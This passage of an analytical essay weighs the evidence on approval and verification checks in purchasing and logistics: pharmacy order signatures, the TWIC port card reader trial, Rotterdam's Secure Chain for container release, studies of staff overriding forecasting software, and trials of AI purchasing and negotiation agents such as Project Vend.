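The supplier's computer must reject an order if someone has altered it, if the signature does not match, or if the certificate is invalid or revoked. It must also reject any drug that the pharmacy's registration does not cover. The most useful requirement for other industries is that nobody may override an invalid result and fill the order.

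Each system needs an independent audit at the start and another whenever its developer changes how it signs or verifies orders. The regulations require the developer to keep the results but not to publish them. They therefore describe how the gate should work but provide no evidence of how often it fails.

The required checks do not cover whether the quantity ordered is reasonable. Wholesalers have a separate duty to assess that, and a genuine order can still be improper. In January 2017, for example, McKesson, one of the largest US drug wholesalers, agreed to pay $150 million to settle government allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders from pharmacies. The case concerned orders from real customers, and a stronger signature would not have changed what they ordered.

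### The port workers' card

A signed order establishes who bought the goods, but someone else usually collects them. In 2002 Congress required a biometric identity card for people who work in the secure areas of US ports. The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) stores a template of the holder's fingerprint, which an electronic reader can compare with the carrier's finger. The card controls entry and does not approve the release of individual containers, but its trial is still useful evidence because it tested biometric readers amid salt, dust and queues of lorries.

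The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started the trial in August 2008 at 17 sites. It cost about $23 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the results "incomplete, inaccurate, and unreliable" in *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2013).

Many cards did not work. The readers were supposed to read them without contact, but the antennas inside the cards often broke. GAO's *TWIC Reader Pilot Review* gives several failure rates:

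| Who reported it | Cards that could not be read without contact |
|---|---|
| Officials from two trial sites | About 70% |
| Coast Guard study, worst site | 49% |
| TSA contractor, checking the same site | 54.5% (60 of 110 cards) |
| Coast Guard study, two other sites | 11% and 13% |

The TSA had no record of any site reporting 70%. It considered the sites' and the Coast Guard's figures imperfect because the people who produced them lacked the tool for confirming that a card was faulty. Workers also did not have to replace broken cards during the trial, so the same card could fail repeatedly. But the TSA accepted that failures were more common than it had expected, and its own contractor's figure was among the higher ones.

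An official at one container terminal said that even a 10% failure rate would be unacceptable. If a lane takes one minute for each lorry and a faulty card adds two minutes, a 10% failure rate cuts the lane's capacity from 60 lorries an hour to 50. A 49% rate cuts it to 30, so the terminal needs twice as many lanes.

The trial could not establish how much the readers delayed entry. For one site, one version of the report listed an entry time of 47 seconds before the readers were installed, and another listed 4 minutes 10 seconds. The TSA also replaced the measured times with a standard estimate of six seconds for a guard to inspect a card by eye. At one site, staff checked only about one person in ten because they feared a traffic jam. At another, drivers who saw a queue at the test lanes used other lanes. Both would make the readers look less disruptive than they would be if everyone had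 to use them.

When a reader rejected a card, the guard could look at the card and let the holder in. The sites did not record how often this happened. Admitting people with broken cards keeps the lorries moving, but they enter without a fingerprint check. If half the cards at a site fail and guards admit the holders anyway, only the other half of the holders have their fingerprints checked. The readers' logs often did not show whether the card, the reader or the finger caused the failure. A firm testing its own gate should record the cause of each failure and what staff did next.

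According to GAO, the government had still not shown how the card would improve security eleven years after the programme began. A 2016 rule nevertheless required card readers at an estimated 525 high-risk facilities. The Federal Register (2024) reports that the Coast Guard then postponed the requirement until May 2029 for 370 of them, which handle dangerous cargo in bulk or receive ships carrying it. The rule remained in force for ports that receive ships certified for more than 1,000 passengers.

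### Replacing the container code

Container terminals instead have to decide whether a driver may take a particular container. In Rotterdam, the shipping line used to email a PIN to its customer, who passed it to the transport company. The port said that people often shared these PINs widely, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024), and anyone with the PIN could in principle collect the container. This helped drug smugglers, who hide cocaine in ordinary cargo and need to reach it before the cargo's owner does.

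Rotterdam's replacement, the Secure Chain, uses electronic transfers of the right to collect a container instead of a code that can be shared. The shipping line transfers this right to its customer, who transfers it to a forwarder or a transport company. Only the authorised transport company can announce its arrival to the terminal and collect the container, according to *Secure chain* by Portbase, which runs the port's shared data system. Since June 2025, all the deep-sea terminals at the Maasvlakte, the newest part of the port, have also checked a number on the driver's card against the transport company registered for that container, according to Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025).

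This resembles dynamic linking, since the right is tied to one company and one container. A stranger who receives a copy of an email can no longer use it to collect the goods. The system still depends on the honesty of the companies in the chain and their staff, and if a forwarder forgets to pass on the right, the container stays where it is.

Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* (2025) reports that terminals had released more than 1.1 million containers this way. That figure shows the system can handle a busy port, which the American readers never did, but not how many thefts it prevented. Portbase also quotes the head of Rotterdam's seaport police, Jan Janse, who said the measures had made the port "substantially more secure". He is well placed to know, but the authorities helped introduce the system, and neither he nor Portbase says how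 many containers criminals collected before and after its introduction.

Falling cocaine seizures in Rotterdam are weak evidence that the Secure Chain reduced smuggling. The Global Initiative, a research organisation that studies organised crime, reports that Rotterdam seized about 40% less cocaine in 2024 than in 2023. Containers from Latin America had joined the Secure Chain on 31 March 2024. But seizures fell further in Antwerp, by more than 60%, and in Germany, by over half, and all three places had introduced several other measures.

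A fall in seizures can also mean that smugglers have changed their methods. The Global Initiative points out that cocaine became much cheaper in parts of western Europe, which suggests that plenty was still arriving. Smugglers were sending smaller loads and using other ports. Rotterdam's chief customs officer, Peter van Buijtenen, agreed in The Brussels Times' *Cocaine seizures fall sharply in the Port of Rotterdam* that "the port is being avoided". This is a success of a kind for the port, but it may only move the problem elsewhere in Europe.

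Earlier projects offer little more evidence. Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam to Trial PIN-free Container Handling* (2020) described a digital replacement for the PIN as significantly less open to fraud, but it did so in the week the three-month trial began, so the claim cannot have come from the trial. Antwerp launched a system called Certified Pick up in January 2021 and planned to replace its PINs in a later phase. *Port of Antwerp*, from logistics.public.lu, called the system more secure while drivers were still using PINs. The case for better security at both ports therefore rests mainly on the design and on claims by its operators and supporters. The design is sound because a right that only one company can use is harder to steal than a number in an email, but nobody has measured how much harder.

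### When people change the order

Someone who approves purchases can often edit them too, for example by cutting an order from 20,000 boxes to 15,000. Experiments with retailers suggest that such overrides often make things worse.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the effect of human overrides at a car-parts retailer. Its merchants could overrule software that made decisions about products, such as which parts to remove from particular stores. For the same product, the researchers randomly assigned some stores to follow the software and others to follow the merchant, so differences between products could not explain the result. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

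Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software learns from past sales. It has years of them for an old brake pad but very few for a part that fits a new car, while a merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road. Merchants may also keep a familiar product on the shelf too long because they are attached to it.

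Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues found similarly mixed results in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), which examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then adjust it. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

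The size of an adjustment probably matters because it reflects the planner's reason for making it. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 boxes to 3,000 may know that a supermarket has booked a promotion, while one who raises it to 1,030 is more likely to be reacting to last week's sales, which the software has already counted. A company could let staff change an order only if they give a reason based on information the software does not have, and later check which kinds of reason turned out to be right. Planners' optimism also means that a request to buy more than the software proposed deserves more suspicion than a request to buy less.

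These results do not show that approval gates lose money. An approver who can only accept or refuse an order cannot replace a good number with a worse one. She can still refuse a good order, but this usually causes a delay and a second request. The experiments also measured routine decisions, which software often makes well, whereas a gate is mainly meant to catch rare and serious errors. Average performance over thousands of routine choices is weak evidence of whether a merchant would notice a mistaken order for 200,000 boxes.

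Such errors do occur when software acts alone. In *Believing in Analytics*, Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two in pricing: a textbook that programs priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. They explain that many firms therefore use software that only recommends, and let managers decide. Almost any manager would have rejected the penny prices, even one whose small corrections to ordinary prices lose money.

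A company can use the difference by letting approvers only approve or refuse an order, and sending any change back as a new order with a reason. It could allow direct edits for new products, where the car-parts merchants did well. The online fashion retailer Zalando uses a looser arrangement for prices. Algorithms set the vast majority, and managers watch and can overrule them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. This "on the loop" oversight is tolerable for a price that the company can correct in minutes, but less so for goods a supplier has already started to make.

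### AI agents that buy and negotiate

Ordinary purchasing software reorders products that a person has already chosen. An AI agent can also find a supplier, ask for a price and decide to stock something new. Few public tests of this exist, and the best known come from a company that makes the agents.

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent looked for products, chose what to stock and set the prices. Its emails went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves. People therefore stood between the agent and the outside world, but their job was to carry out its orders without judging them.

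The shop lost money, and its worst decision was to buy many metal cubes after an employee asked for a tungsten one, then sell them for less than it paid. Requiring approval for each purchase might not have prevented this, because the cubes were a real product that customers wanted and the loss appeared only when the agent set the selling price. To catch the loss, an approver would have needed to see the purchase and selling prices on the same screen.

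In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic added another AI agent as a manager. The manager approved requests for discounts and other generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. As with Claude Code's users, a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But an approver built on a similar model probably shares many of the first agent's weaknesses, much as the three Citibank employees shared one mistaken belief. Anthropic reported more benefit from a simple procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

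Project Vend did not compare purchases that a person had approved with purchases that nobody had in either phase, so it does not show how much a human gate would have saved. Its results also may not apply to factories, because the shop sold snacks to people who enjoyed testing its limits, and a factory's suppliers have different motives.

Automated negotiation has produced larger numbers but no better evidence about how well approval works. Pactum's software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached in a trial that Walmart described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. Buyers set the acceptable terms beforehand, so this worked much like a mandate. A Walmart executive co-wrote the article, and the agreement rate does not show whether a human buyer would have got better terms or rejected some of the deals. A company can find out at little risk by having an agent propose orders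 and terms for a month without sending them, while buyers make their own decisions without seeing its proposals. Comparing the cases where they disagree would show what an approver needs to look for.
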